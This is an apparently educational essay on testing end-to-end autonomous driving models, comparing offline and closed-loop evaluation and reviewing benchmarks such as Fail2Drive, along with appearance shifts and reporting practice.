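The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. If the error alternates between 1° left and 1° right at 20 frames per second, the mean absolute error is still 1°, but the car drifts only about a centimetre in those 4.3 seconds.

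A large error on a single frame can also be harmless. An error of 20° that lasts for one frame, or 0.05 seconds, changes the heading by 0.35°, as much as an error of 1° does in one second. The car then drifts sideways by 9 centimetres per second until the model corrects the heading. The steering motor might not complete such a brief movement.

Correction can also make a constant bias harmless. In the earlier example of the swapped cameras, a model given a view from half a metre off centre steered back by about 2.8°. If the correction is proportional to the offset, a car with a bias of 1° settles 18 centimetres from the centre, where the correction cancels the bias. A model with the same bias but no ability to recover would leave the lane. Recordings of a well-driven car contain too few off-centre views to tell these models apart.

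### How often the two kinds of test disagreed

Ul Haq and colleagues measured the disagreement between offline and closed-loop tests in 2019, using two models from the Udacity challenge, Autumn and Chauffeur. They generated 50 random scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, with varied roads, weather and traffic. In the offline test, the simulator's autopilot drove each scenario, and they compared the models' steering angles with the autopilot's. In the closed-loop test, the model steered, and they recorded its greatest distance from the centre of the lane. A model passed the offline test if its mean absolute error was under 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if it stayed within about a metre of the centre.

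| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 4 | 9 |
| Passed offline, failed in closed loop | 22 | 17 |
| Failed offline, passed in closed loop | 0 | 0 |
| Failed both tests | 24 | 24 |

The offline and closed-loop tests gave different results in 44 per cent of scenarios for Autumn and 34 per cent for Chauffeur, and the offline test was always the more lenient. In one scenario the steering error stayed below 1° on every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

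The models failed 87 of the 100 closed-loop runs, which left few chances for a run with a large offline error to succeed. Still, if the two tests were unrelated, about four of Chauffeur's nine successful runs should have had a large offline error, and none did. In these scenarios, a large average error reliably predicted failure, but a small one was only weak evidence that the model would succeed.

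The team extended the study in 2021 to 90 scenarios and a third model, Komanda. The tests disagreed in 46 per cent of scenarios for Autumn, 63 per cent for Chauffeur and 60 per cent for Komanda. In two of the 270 runs, the model failed only the offline test. In both runs, the error was just above the limit and the road was too short for the drift to grow. The team also looked for types of road or weather in which an offline test would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they had found no rule that predicted agreement with more than 71 per cent accuracy.

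Part of the disagreement may come from the limits. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5° as the error that moves a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct for a car driving straight at 2.5° to the lane, but a constant steering error keeps turning the car. If the 2.5° is measured at the road wheels, the drift formula with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres gives a sideways movement of 4.1 metres in that time, and the offline limit would be far too lenient. If it is measured at the steering wheel, the car moves only 0.26 metres, and the limit would be too strict. They found no statement of which unit Udacity's labels use, but they report that many disagreements remained when they halved the limit.

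### A replication that found agreement

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the comparison and reached nearly the opposite result. They had two main objections to the original method. First, the autopilot and the model take different paths, so the autopilot's angles are not the right labels for the frames the model sees. Second, an average over the whole scenario includes long stretches before anything goes wrong. For example, an error of 0.5° for 30 seconds followed by 10° for 3 seconds averages only 1.4°.

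The researchers used the Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale radio-controlled car, and a simulated copy of it. They trained versions of the models Autumn and Chauffeur for each, then altered the camera images with effects such as blur and fog until the car left the track. They scored only the three seconds (63 frames) before each failure. They labeled each frame with the human steering angle from the most similar training image of the same part of the track. Each model had 18 failed and 18 successful runs in each environment.

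| Model and environment | Agreement | Failures missed offline | False alarms offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulated | 94% | 2 | 0 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Autumn, physical car | 83% | 2 | 4 |
| Chauffeur, physical car | 86% | 0 | 5 |

When the researchers averaged over whole simulated runs, as in the original study, the offline test again missed many failures. Their table lists 20 missed out of 36, but the percentages in their text imply 26.

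The replication shows that large steering errors come before most failures, but not that a tester could have found them in a recording, because the frames come from the model's own driving and picking the last three seconds before a failure requires a closed-loop run in which the car fails. The test was also easier than it looks, because every failed run had altered images and every successful run had clean ones. All 18 successful runs for each model and environment came from a single lap. The study therefore has no runs in which the car stayed on the track despite altered images, and those are the runs most likely to cause false alarms.

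The nine false alarms on the physical car show how a model can steer differently from a human and still drive well. Stocco and colleagues examined the four from Autumn. In one, the human was correcting the car's path after a bend, while the model steered almost straight. In another, the human steered moderately through a right-hand bend, and the model steered fully to the right. In a third, the model began to turn left a few frames before the human did.

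The criticism of averages applies to ordinary offline tests. Alongside the overall average, a tester can report the signed error over the worst three-second stretch of each recording, since errors in the same direction add up to a drift.

### Newer planners and better offline scores

Models that plan a whole path have the same problem if the offline score is only the distance from the human's path. Wang and colleagues compared published results for seven planners. UniAD had the smallest path error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest closed-loop driving score. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the highest driving score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a higher score. The figures in their table give a weaker correlation, −0.14.

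NAVSIM's score predicted closed-loop performance much better. It is based on whether a planned path avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress, and across eight planners it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score in Bench2Drive. Some rankings still differed. SafeDrive was third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because the protocol they used for these scores reports slow driving separately. Eight planners is also a small sample. NAVSIM's checks need a planned path, which a network that outputs only a steering angle doesn't produce.

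### Image changes and closed-loop failures: a 2025 benchmark

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, altered the images while the model was driving. They collected 38 kinds of image change from the literature and kept 32, leaving out those that could make the road impossible to follow, such as large rotations, and one blur effect that took too long to compute for each frame. They set five strengths for each change, up to the strongest at which they could still understand the scene.

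The driving model was a version of DAVE-2 that controls speed as well as steering. The team trained one copy in Udacity's simulator and another in the Donkey Car simulator. Without image changes, both completed all ten test roads. The team then tested each change at five strengths on every road, for 50 runs per simulator. A run failed if the car left the road or did not finish within 200 seconds. The table shows some of the most harmful changes. The total of 1,650 runs per simulator counts higher and lower saturation as separate changes.

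| Image change | Udacity: left the road | Udacity: out of time | Donkey Car: left the road | Donkey Car: out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False colours | 38 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Snow | 35 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Shifted image | 29 | 11 | 18 | 0 |
| JPEG artefacts | 1 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Contrast | 4 | 1 | 17 | 7 |
| Higher saturation | 11 | 5 | 0 | 27 |
| All changes | 315 | 111 | 177 | 67 |

About a quarter of the failures in each simulator were time-outs. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute some of these to the model's speed control, so an offline test of steering alone could miss them.

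The failure rate was 26 per cent in Udacity's simulator and 15 per cent in the Donkey Car simulator, and the most harmful changes differed between the two. The researchers suggest that this is due to physics, because Udacity's simulator models wheel friction while the Donkey Car simulator moves the car directly. But the images and the trained copy of DAVE-2 also differed between the simulators, so these could be the cause instead.

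#### Fine-tuning for new roads and weather

The team then used Udacity's simulator and a new set of test roads to test whether training on altered images would help with simulated weather. The original model drove two more roads with altered images while a conventional controller, which was given the course of the road, recorded the correct steering and speed without controlling the car. The team fine-tuned the model on this data for one epoch.

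Lambertenghi and colleagues describe 15 test roads, but their success rates fit 14. Three failures would give a success rate of 80 per cent on 15 roads and 78.6 per cent on 14. They print 78, apparently cutting off the decimals. Five failures on 14 roads gives the 64 per cent they report for the original model. The other rates also fit 14 roads, except the one for the darkest setting, where the table lists seven failures and a success rate of 5 per cent. Seven failures on 14 roads would be 50 per cent, so the 5 is probably a misprint.

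The table below gives the number of roads completed out of 14, worked out from the failures:

| Condition | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 | 11 |
| Fog | 2 | 8 |
| Dawn | 8 | 9 |
| Rain | 6 | 11 |
| Snow | 5 | 11 |
| Moonlight | 3 | 11 |
| Starlight | 3 | 11 |
| Dark and overcast | 7 | 12 |

Across the seven changed conditions, the model completed 34 of 98 runs before fine-tuning and 73 afterwards. The researchers report an improvement of up to 80 per cent, but that figure relies on the misprinted 5. With the 5 corrected, the success rate in the dark and overcast setting rose by 36 percentage points, and the largest gain was 57 points, in moonlight and starlight.

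The extra training data added altered images and new roads. Because the model was driving, the data also included views from wherever the model's errors had taken the car. Those views, paired with correct commands, are the examples of recovery that human recordings lack. The new roads alone probably explain little, since the model completed only two more roads in normal conditions. The results cannot separate the benefit of the altered images from that of the recovery examples. Fine-tuning another copy on the same two roads with clean images would be a useful control.

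Fine-tuning also made the driving less steady in most conditions. In normal conditions, sideways jitter rose from 2.3 to 5.2 per cent. However, the team calculated jitter only for completed roads, so the second figure includes roads that the original model failed to complete, which may be harder to drive smoothly.

### The gap between simulated and real roads

Most closed-loop tests run in a simulator, where the data already differ from what a model trained on real recordings has seen. This difference may partly explain the many failures in PreScan, since both models were trained on real images.

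Ul Haq and colleagues tested whether simulated images could stand in for real ones. They matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of Udacity's test recording that had similar steering angles, then compared each model's error on the two. The errors differed by less than 2.5° in 97 per cent of pairs for Autumn and 68 per cent for Chauffeur, and the researchers concluded that simulated images were a reliable substitute. But 2.5° was a generous tolerance, since the mean absolute error on the real recording was only 0.85° for Autumn and 1.4° for Chauffeur. The errors on real and simulated images differed by an average of about 0.7° for Autumn and 2.0° for Chauffeur, so Chauffeur's average difference was larger than its mean error on the real recording.

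A better reply is to make the simulated images more realistic. Stocco and colleagues used CycleGAN in their 2023 replication to translate images between the real and simulated tracks, and diffusion models can edit a simulator's images as the car drives. Neither method changes the simulator's physics, such as tyre grip or the delay before the wheels respond.

The most direct evidence comes from *Mind the Gap!*, in which Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran the same tests on a physical Donkey Car on an 11-metre track and on a simulated copy with matching camera settings. They trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately for each environment. On clean images, the distributions of steering angles in the two environments were statistically indistinguishable, so comparing steering angles alone would have missed that the cars followed different paths and that the physical car made sharper and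 more frequent corrections.

The team then altered the images in 285 ways (19 effects, five strengths and three models) and scored how badly each run failed:

| Result | Blur, noise, weather and similar effects | Adversarial patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Equally severe in both | 165 | 20 |
| Worse on the physical car | 76 | 0 |
| Worse in simulation | 44 | 16 |

Simulated results were more often too optimistic than too pessimistic for ordinary image effects, but they were never too optimistic for adversarial patterns, perhaps because noise in real images disrupts them. An engineer therefore cannot correct simulated results by adding a fixed margin.

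Simulation was still useful for deciding what to test on the physical car. Of 86 tests that the models passed in simulation, they failed 25 on the track. Stocco and colleagues ranked the tests by the model's uncertainty in simulation, measured with dropout. The 42 most uncertain tests contained 21 of the failures. The other 44 contained four, and in all four the car left the track and could not return. Skipping those 44 would have avoided just over half of the physical tests but missed 16 per cent of the failures. These results come from one small track and a car driving at 5 km/h without traffic, so the proportions may differ for a full-size car.

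### When an offline test is enough

An offline test is enough when the model's output does not move the car. For example, a system that only warns a driver about leaving the lane does not affect the next frame, so its errors cannot build up.

An offline test is a good first filter for a model that steers. In the 2019 study, every scenario with a large average error ended in a closed-loop failure. The false alarms on the physical Donkey Car are a reason to look at the frames before rejecting a model, since it may just take bends differently from the human. Offline error can also help compare versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which offline error and closed-loop failures followed a regular relationship as data and computing power grew, but only within one family of models.

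A closed-loop test is needed to conclude that a car will stay in its lane, recover from its own errors or react to traffic. For this reason, the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats offline scores as auxiliary indicators. Closed-loop tests are also needed to choose between designs, because designs with the same average error may differ in their ability to recover.

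A tester needs both recorded frames and closed-loop driving to evaluate a model in a new environment. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react. In the earlier example of a city at dusk, the recorded frames have the right light and streets but cannot show what happens after the model makes an error. A simulated dusk drive can show this, but its images are artificial. A model that does badly on either test is not ready for the road. A model that passes both should next go to a closed test track, where the tester should first repeat the simulated drives on which it was least certain.

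## Measuring what a driving model loses in a new environment

Full driving models choose a path and a speed as well as a steering angle. When one crashes on an unfamiliar route, the unfamiliar element may not be the cause, because the model might also have crashed there under familiar conditions. To measure how much performance the model loses in a new environment, the tester also needs its score on a familiar version of the same drive.

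### One hundred pairs of routes

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 such pairs in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair follow the same road with the same traffic settings. The familiar route contains a standard CARLA scenario or an ordinary stretch of driving, and the shifted route changes one thing. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road on the familiar route, and an animal crosses at the same place on the shifted one. The routes average 219 metres and each tests a single situation, so the cause of a failure is usually clear.

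The shifts fall into 17 classes, which the researchers group into four categories:

| Category | Classes | Example of a familiar route | Its shifted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 5 | A pedestrian crosses the road | An animal crosses the road |
| Avoiding | 3 | A car parked in the usual position juts into the lane | The car stands at an odd angle |
| New behaviour | 4 | The road is clear | Trucks block the whole road for 60 seconds |
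| Distraction | 5 | The roadside is empty | A construction site stands beside the road |

The benchmark uses two scores. The *driving score* (DS) multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions such as collisions. The *success rate* (SR) is the share of runs that reach the end without an infraction, not counting slow driving. The researchers combine the two in a harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower score:

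$$\text{HM}=\frac{2\cdot\text{DS}\cdot\text{SR}}{\text{DS}+\text{SR}}$$

The tests covered seven learned models and a rule-based expert program, with three runs of every route. PlanT 2.0 gets the positions of surrounding objects from the simulator, TransFuser++ uses a camera and lidar, and the other five learned models use cameras alone.

| Model | Success, familiar | Success, shifted | Relative drop | Combined score, familiar | Combined score, shifted |
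|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% | 80.8 | 67.5 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% | 72.4 | 61.5 |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% | 41.2 | 33.9 |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% | 96.3 | 94.6 |

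SimLingo, which combines a camera with a language model, lost 24.3 percentage points of success. The relative drop divides this by the familiar score:

$$\frac{79.3-55.0}{79.3}=30.6\%$$

SimLingo succeeded in about 238 of 300 runs on the familiar routes and 165 of 300 on the shifted ones. The average relative drop in success for the seven learned models was 22.8 per cent.

The expert's results show that nearly all the shifted routes can be driven successfully. Comparing the expert with the learned models would be unfair, because the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios and it has access to the simulator's internal state. A route that the expert fails may still be passable. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed a vending machine at the edge of a lane, and the expert hit it in every run although there was always room to pass. They recommend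 measuring the free space directly.

### How PlanT lost its lead

PlanT 2.0 had the best combined score of the learned models on familiar routes, at 86.4. On shifted routes it fell to 64.8, below TransFuser++ at 67.5. A developer who chose by the score on familiar routes would have picked PlanT 2.0, much as choosing by validation error would have led to the wrong steering network in Byun and colleagues' experiments.

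The reversal is small. TransFuser++ succeeded in 61.1 per cent of the shifted runs and PlanT in 58.0 per cent. The results are stronger evidence that PlanT lost its advantage than that TransFuser++ is the better model in new situations.

PlanT receives object positions directly and does not have to recognise objects in an image, so its mistakes must come from how it uses those positions. When the researchers removed the cones from a construction site and left only the large warning sign, PlanT's combined score fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than a blocked lane. TransFuser++ seems to have relied on the sign instead, since its score fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the sign.

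Newer models do better on both familiar and shifted routes, but they still score much lower on the shifted ones. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists combined scores of 93.3 on familiar routes and 78.3 on shifted routes for BridgeDrive, 91.7 and 74.8 for TFv6, and 85.3 and 74.9 for BevAD. BevAD, which uses only cameras, scores 6.4 points lower than TFv6 on familiar routes but about the same on shifted ones.

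### Which shifts cost the most

Gerstenecker and colleagues examined the four models with familiar scores above 70 more closely. The table gives each model's combined score on shifted routes, with the change from the familiar routes in brackets:

| Category | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) | −4.4% |
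| Braking | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | −7.2% |
| Avoiding | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | −33.6% |
| New behaviour | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) | −53.6% |

The models mostly kept driving when something irrelevant stood beside the road, although PlanT swerved around a mailbox that was not in its way. They also braked fairly reliably for unfamiliar things. HiP-AD recognised animals better if they had long, visible legs, like those of the pedestrians in its training data.

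Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle was much harder. In the class with custom-built obstacles, the four models had combined scores between 11 and 23, even though the obstacles were large and plainly visible. TransFuser++ failed to detect an obstacle that was clear in its lidar data. Many of the new objects come from the same source as CARLA's standard ones, so an unusual visual style is unlikely to explain the failures.

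The new-behaviour category has the largest drop, but its paired routes also differ most in difficulty. In three of its four classes, the familiar route is an ordinary drive with nothing in the way. In the fourth, the familiar route has a construction site, and the shifted route adds a pedestrian. The drop therefore reflects a harder task as well as unfamiliarity. In one class, a wall blocks the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it, and all four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. A second control route, blocked by an ordinary car, would show whether the picture caused the failures or the models had never learned to wait. The avoidance pairs isolate the effect of unfamiliarity better because both routes contain an obstacle.

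Results for a single class also depend on few routes, since 100 pairs spread over 17 classes is about six pairs per class. The type of infraction also matters. When the researchers partly covered stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6 to 33 per cent. The model still detected the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as a violation.

### Why a small drop can be misleading

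A model can show only a small drop because it already drives poorly on familiar routes. TCP's driving score fell by 0.8 per cent, from 24.7 to 24.5, the smallest drop of the seven models, but TCP had the lowest driving score on both kinds of route. Relative changes can be even more misleading within a category. UniAD's combined score for avoiding obstacles rose by 84.2 per cent on shifted routes, but only from about 7 to 13.

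The size of the gap also depends on whether the tester counts successes or failures:

| Model | Success, familiar | Success, shifted | Points lost | Relative drop in success | Failures, shifted ÷ familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% | 1.1 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% | 1.8 |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% | 2.2 |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 20.0 | 21.1% | 5.0 |

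BridgeDrive's relative drop in success is close to TCP's, but BridgeDrive fails five times as often on shifted routes as on familiar ones, the largest increase in the table. It is also the best of these models on both kinds of route. A reader could not tell this from only one of the three measures of the gap.

The gap between scores on familiar and shifted routes can narrow because a model gets worse on familiar ones. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a safety guard for TFv6 that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The guard raised the combined score by 5.8 points on shifted routes and lowered it by 2.3 points on familiar ones, which shrank the gap from 16.9 to 8.8 points. More than a quarter of that reduction came from worse driving on familiar routes.

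### When crashing scores better than stopping

The same guard improved success on shifted routes by 15.0 per cent but the driving score by only 0.6 per cent. One likely reason is that a car that stops to avoid a crash may not finish its route, so it gets no collision penalty but loses points for the distance it did not cover. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a system that checks a model's planned path before the car follows it. Most of the routes newly completed with this system had previously ended in collisions, but in some cases the car avoided a collision and then stayed stopped because the system found no safe way forward.

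Bulat and colleagues tested how such stops affect the driving score. They parked two cars on opposite sides of a road in CARLA and reduced the gap between them in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to zero. The test car was 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers required a gap of at least 2.30 metres to allow for mirrors and a safety margin. The four narrowest gaps were below this limit, so the correct decision was to stop. Each model drove three times at each width, so it had 12 runs in which it should have stopped.

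| Model | Stopped at a blocked gap | Hit the parked cars | Driving score, blocked gaps | Driving score, all gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 0 | 12 | 52.2 | 67.8 |
| TransFuser++ | 12 | 0 | 40.6 | 65.6 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 0 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 12 | 36.1 | 62.7 |
| Rule-based expert | 12 | 0 | 37.8 | 59.2 |

SimLingo hit the parked cars in every blocked run and still scored higher than the three models that always stopped. BridgeDrive also hit them every time but had the lowest score on blocked gaps, so hitting the cars does not always lead to a higher score. Fail2Drive's blocked-road routes avoid the problem of a model that crashes outscoring one that stops, because the obstacle disappears after 60 seconds and a model that waited can finish the route.

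For tests with permanent obstacles, Bulat and colleagues propose a different score, *decision accuracy*:

$$\text{DA}=\tfrac12\big[P(\text{clean pass}\mid\text{passable})+P(\text{stop}\mid\text{blocked})\big]$$

A model scores 0.5 if it always stops and at most 0.5 if it always drives on. SimLingo never stopped at a blocked gap in the parked-car test, so it cannot score above 0.5 there. On average across the scenario types that include a reason to stop, the rule-based expert scored 0.74 and TFv6, the best learned model, scored 0.60. The scores depend on where the researchers set the limit between passable and blocked. PlanT drove through a 2.07-metre gap three times without touching either car, although the gap counted as blocked.

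Changing one quantity in steps also shows where a model's behaviour changes, which a single pair of routes cannot show. Bulat and colleagues estimate the probabilities that a model attempts a gap and that it passes cleanly, both as functions of the gap's width. The width at which either probability crosses one half is a *failure boundary*. If a model still attempts gaps of 2.2 metres but passes cleanly only above 2.6 metres, the widths in between are dangerous, and a tester can check how common they are in the new city.

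A boundary for one situation does not apply to another. Models that reliably stopped at a blocked gap rarely waited for a break in oncoming traffic before turning left.

### A new city changes everything at once

Real cities differ in several ways at once. In the earlier SparseDrive experiment from *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, the buildings, the road layout and the side of the road all changed between Boston and the three Singapore districts, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the higher path error. Traffic speed may have changed too. A car moving twice as fast covers twice the distance in the same time, so the same proportional mistake produces twice the error in metres.

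The Boston score is also an uncertain baseline. Boston supplies 55.8 per cent of the nuScenes training data, and it is unclear from the description of the experiment whether SparseDrive had trained on the Boston scenes used for scoring. Its Boston error of 0.61 metres may therefore be lower than its error on new Boston streets would be. The Queenstown error of 1.08 metres was 77 per cent higher than the Boston error, but if the error on new Boston streets were 0.80 metres, the increase would be only 35 per cent.

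Scoring conventions can change a model's measured error as much as a change of city does. With strong noise in the images, SparseDrive's average error is 1.50 metres in one of the paper's tables, while the figures in another average 0.78 metres. The first table reports the error only at the end of each prediction period, and the second probably averages it along the path. The four city scores appear in one table and presumably use the same convention, but comparing them with another paper's results requires checking how that paper scores error.

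Collision rates are even less stable. In a small set of Singapore scenes where road users interact closely, the Boston-trained model had a path error of 0.84 metres, lower than in any of the three districts. But its collision rate was 1.15 per cent, more than twice the rate in Holland Village, the worst district. The rate fell to 0.51 per cent when the researchers added fog to these scenes and to 0.19 per cent when they changed the brightness. Fog is unlikely to make driving safer, and the set makes up less than 5 per cent of the Singapore test data, so a few collisions could account for the differences.

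A tester could separate some of the causes by training a second copy of the model on mirrored Boston images with the steering reversed. Traffic keeps left in those images, so this copy's drop in performance in Singapore would not include the effect of switching sides of the road. Mirroring also reverses the lettering on signs, which is a minor drawback.

### Changing only the appearance

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, measured the effect of appearance separately. They used the image generator Flux to redraw each of 2,304 real NAVSIM scenes in ten styles, including heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk, motion blur and the toy-like look of CARLA. The redrawing was meant to leave the road and traffic unchanged, so the human driver's original path still applied. They tested three planners that choose their paths in different ways and scored them with a version of the NAVSIM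 metric.

They also tried two remedies. One was to train the planners on five of the styles and test them on the other five. The other was to replace the planner's image-processing network with DINOv3, a network trained on a very large collection of general images, and to keep its weights fixed while the rest of the planner learned to drive. The table shows results for the five test styles:

| Planner | Score, original images | Score, restyled images | Relative drop | Drop after training on other styles | Drop with DINOv3 |
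|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

The planners lost points in different ways. LTF left the road more often, and its score for staying on the road fell from 92.4 to 87.5. GTRS-Dense mainly drove more hesitantly. Its progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9, while its score for staying on the road fell by less than two points.

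DINOv3's broad training was not enough by itself. In a separate test with a smaller version of the network, the drop was 2.2 per cent when its weights stayed fixed and 7.5 per cent when training on driving data updated them. Training on driving data from one set of conditions apparently made the network rely on how those conditions looked.

As with other edited images, the experiment depends on Flux leaving the road in place. If Flux had often moved kerbs or vehicles, the planners using DINOv3 should also have lost many points, but they lost no more than 1 per cent. Most of the drop for the original planners therefore probably comes from the change in appearance.

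These losses are not directly comparable with those in Fail2Drive, because NAVSIM scores only a few seconds of driving, which gives errors little time to build up. A tester also cannot subtract 6 to 10 per cent from SparseDrive's loss in Singapore and attribute the rest to road layout, because the planners and scores differ.

### What to report and when to accept a model

A report on a new environment should give both scores as well as the gap, and it should divide the results by kind of shift. For SimLingo on Fail2Drive, the main figures would be:

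| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Success on familiar routes | 79.3% |
| Success on shifted routes | 55.0% |
| Gap | 24.3 points, a relative drop of 30.6% |
| Combined score by kind of shift | Distraction 86.8, braking 71.1, avoiding 45.9, new behaviour 31.2 |
| Size of the test | 100 pairs of routes, three runs each |
| 95% interval for shifted success | About 45 to 64% |

The interval treats the 100 shifted routes as independent and does not count the repeated runs as extra routes. *TrajWAM* (2026) similarly reports 166 successes on 220 routes, or 75.5 per cent, with an interval of 69.4 to 80.7 per cent. To calculate an interval for the gap, the tester should resample whole pairs, so that each shifted route stays with its familiar version.

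Gerstenecker and colleagues chose shifts that would expose weaknesses, without trying to match how often each shift occurs, so the 55.0 per cent is not a forecast for any city. To estimate performance in one city, the tester has to weight each kind of shift by its expected frequency there.

A report should also specify whether the developers had already worked with the shifted routes. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on them. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, show how much prior access can matter. Their system surrounds a driving model with separate skills, such as passing an obstacle or timing a merge. Coding agents study records of past drives and revise the skills while the model's weights stay fixed. The table gives SimLingo's success on Fail2Drive, averaged over familiar and shifted routes:

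| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| SimLingo alone | 67.2% |
| With the system, before any revision on Fail2Drive | 80.0% |
| With the system, after revision on Fail2Drive | 92.0% |

Only the first two results come from a system that was new to the benchmark. Almost half of the total gain came after the developers had used Fail2Drive to improve the system. Huang and colleagues also report results for routes they had left out of the revision, but these routes were easier. Without the system, another model, AutoMoT, had a driving score of 79.5 on them, compared with 74.8 on the whole benchmark. The routes were probably easier because the developers had picked difficult ones to work on.

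A team should fix the acceptance threshold before the test, or it may be tempted to choose one that the model meets. *SRP* (2026) applies the same principle to thresholds for warning that a driving model is about to fail, setting them on familiar routes and keeping them unchanged on new ones. On 220 new routes in Bench2Drive, the warnings caught 69 to 72 per cent of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7 to 6.4 per cent. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, they caught only 50 to 68 per cent. Adjusting the thresholds to the new routes could have hidden such weaknesses.

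The threshold should apply to the score on shifted routes rather than the gap, because a model that drives badly everywhere can have a small gap. Suppose a team requires the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for success to be above 90 per cent. With 100 independent routes, the model needs at least 96 successes. Even Fail2Drive's rule-based expert, at 95.3 per cent, would narrowly miss that threshold. With 300 different routes, the same success rate would pass, because the lower end of the interval would be about 92 per cent.

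The team also needs a minimum score for each kind of shift, because a high score on one kind does not make up for crashes on another. TransFuser++ scored 93.7 on routes with distractions, such as a construction site beside the road, but 47.2 on routes that required new behaviour, such as avoiding trucks that block the road.
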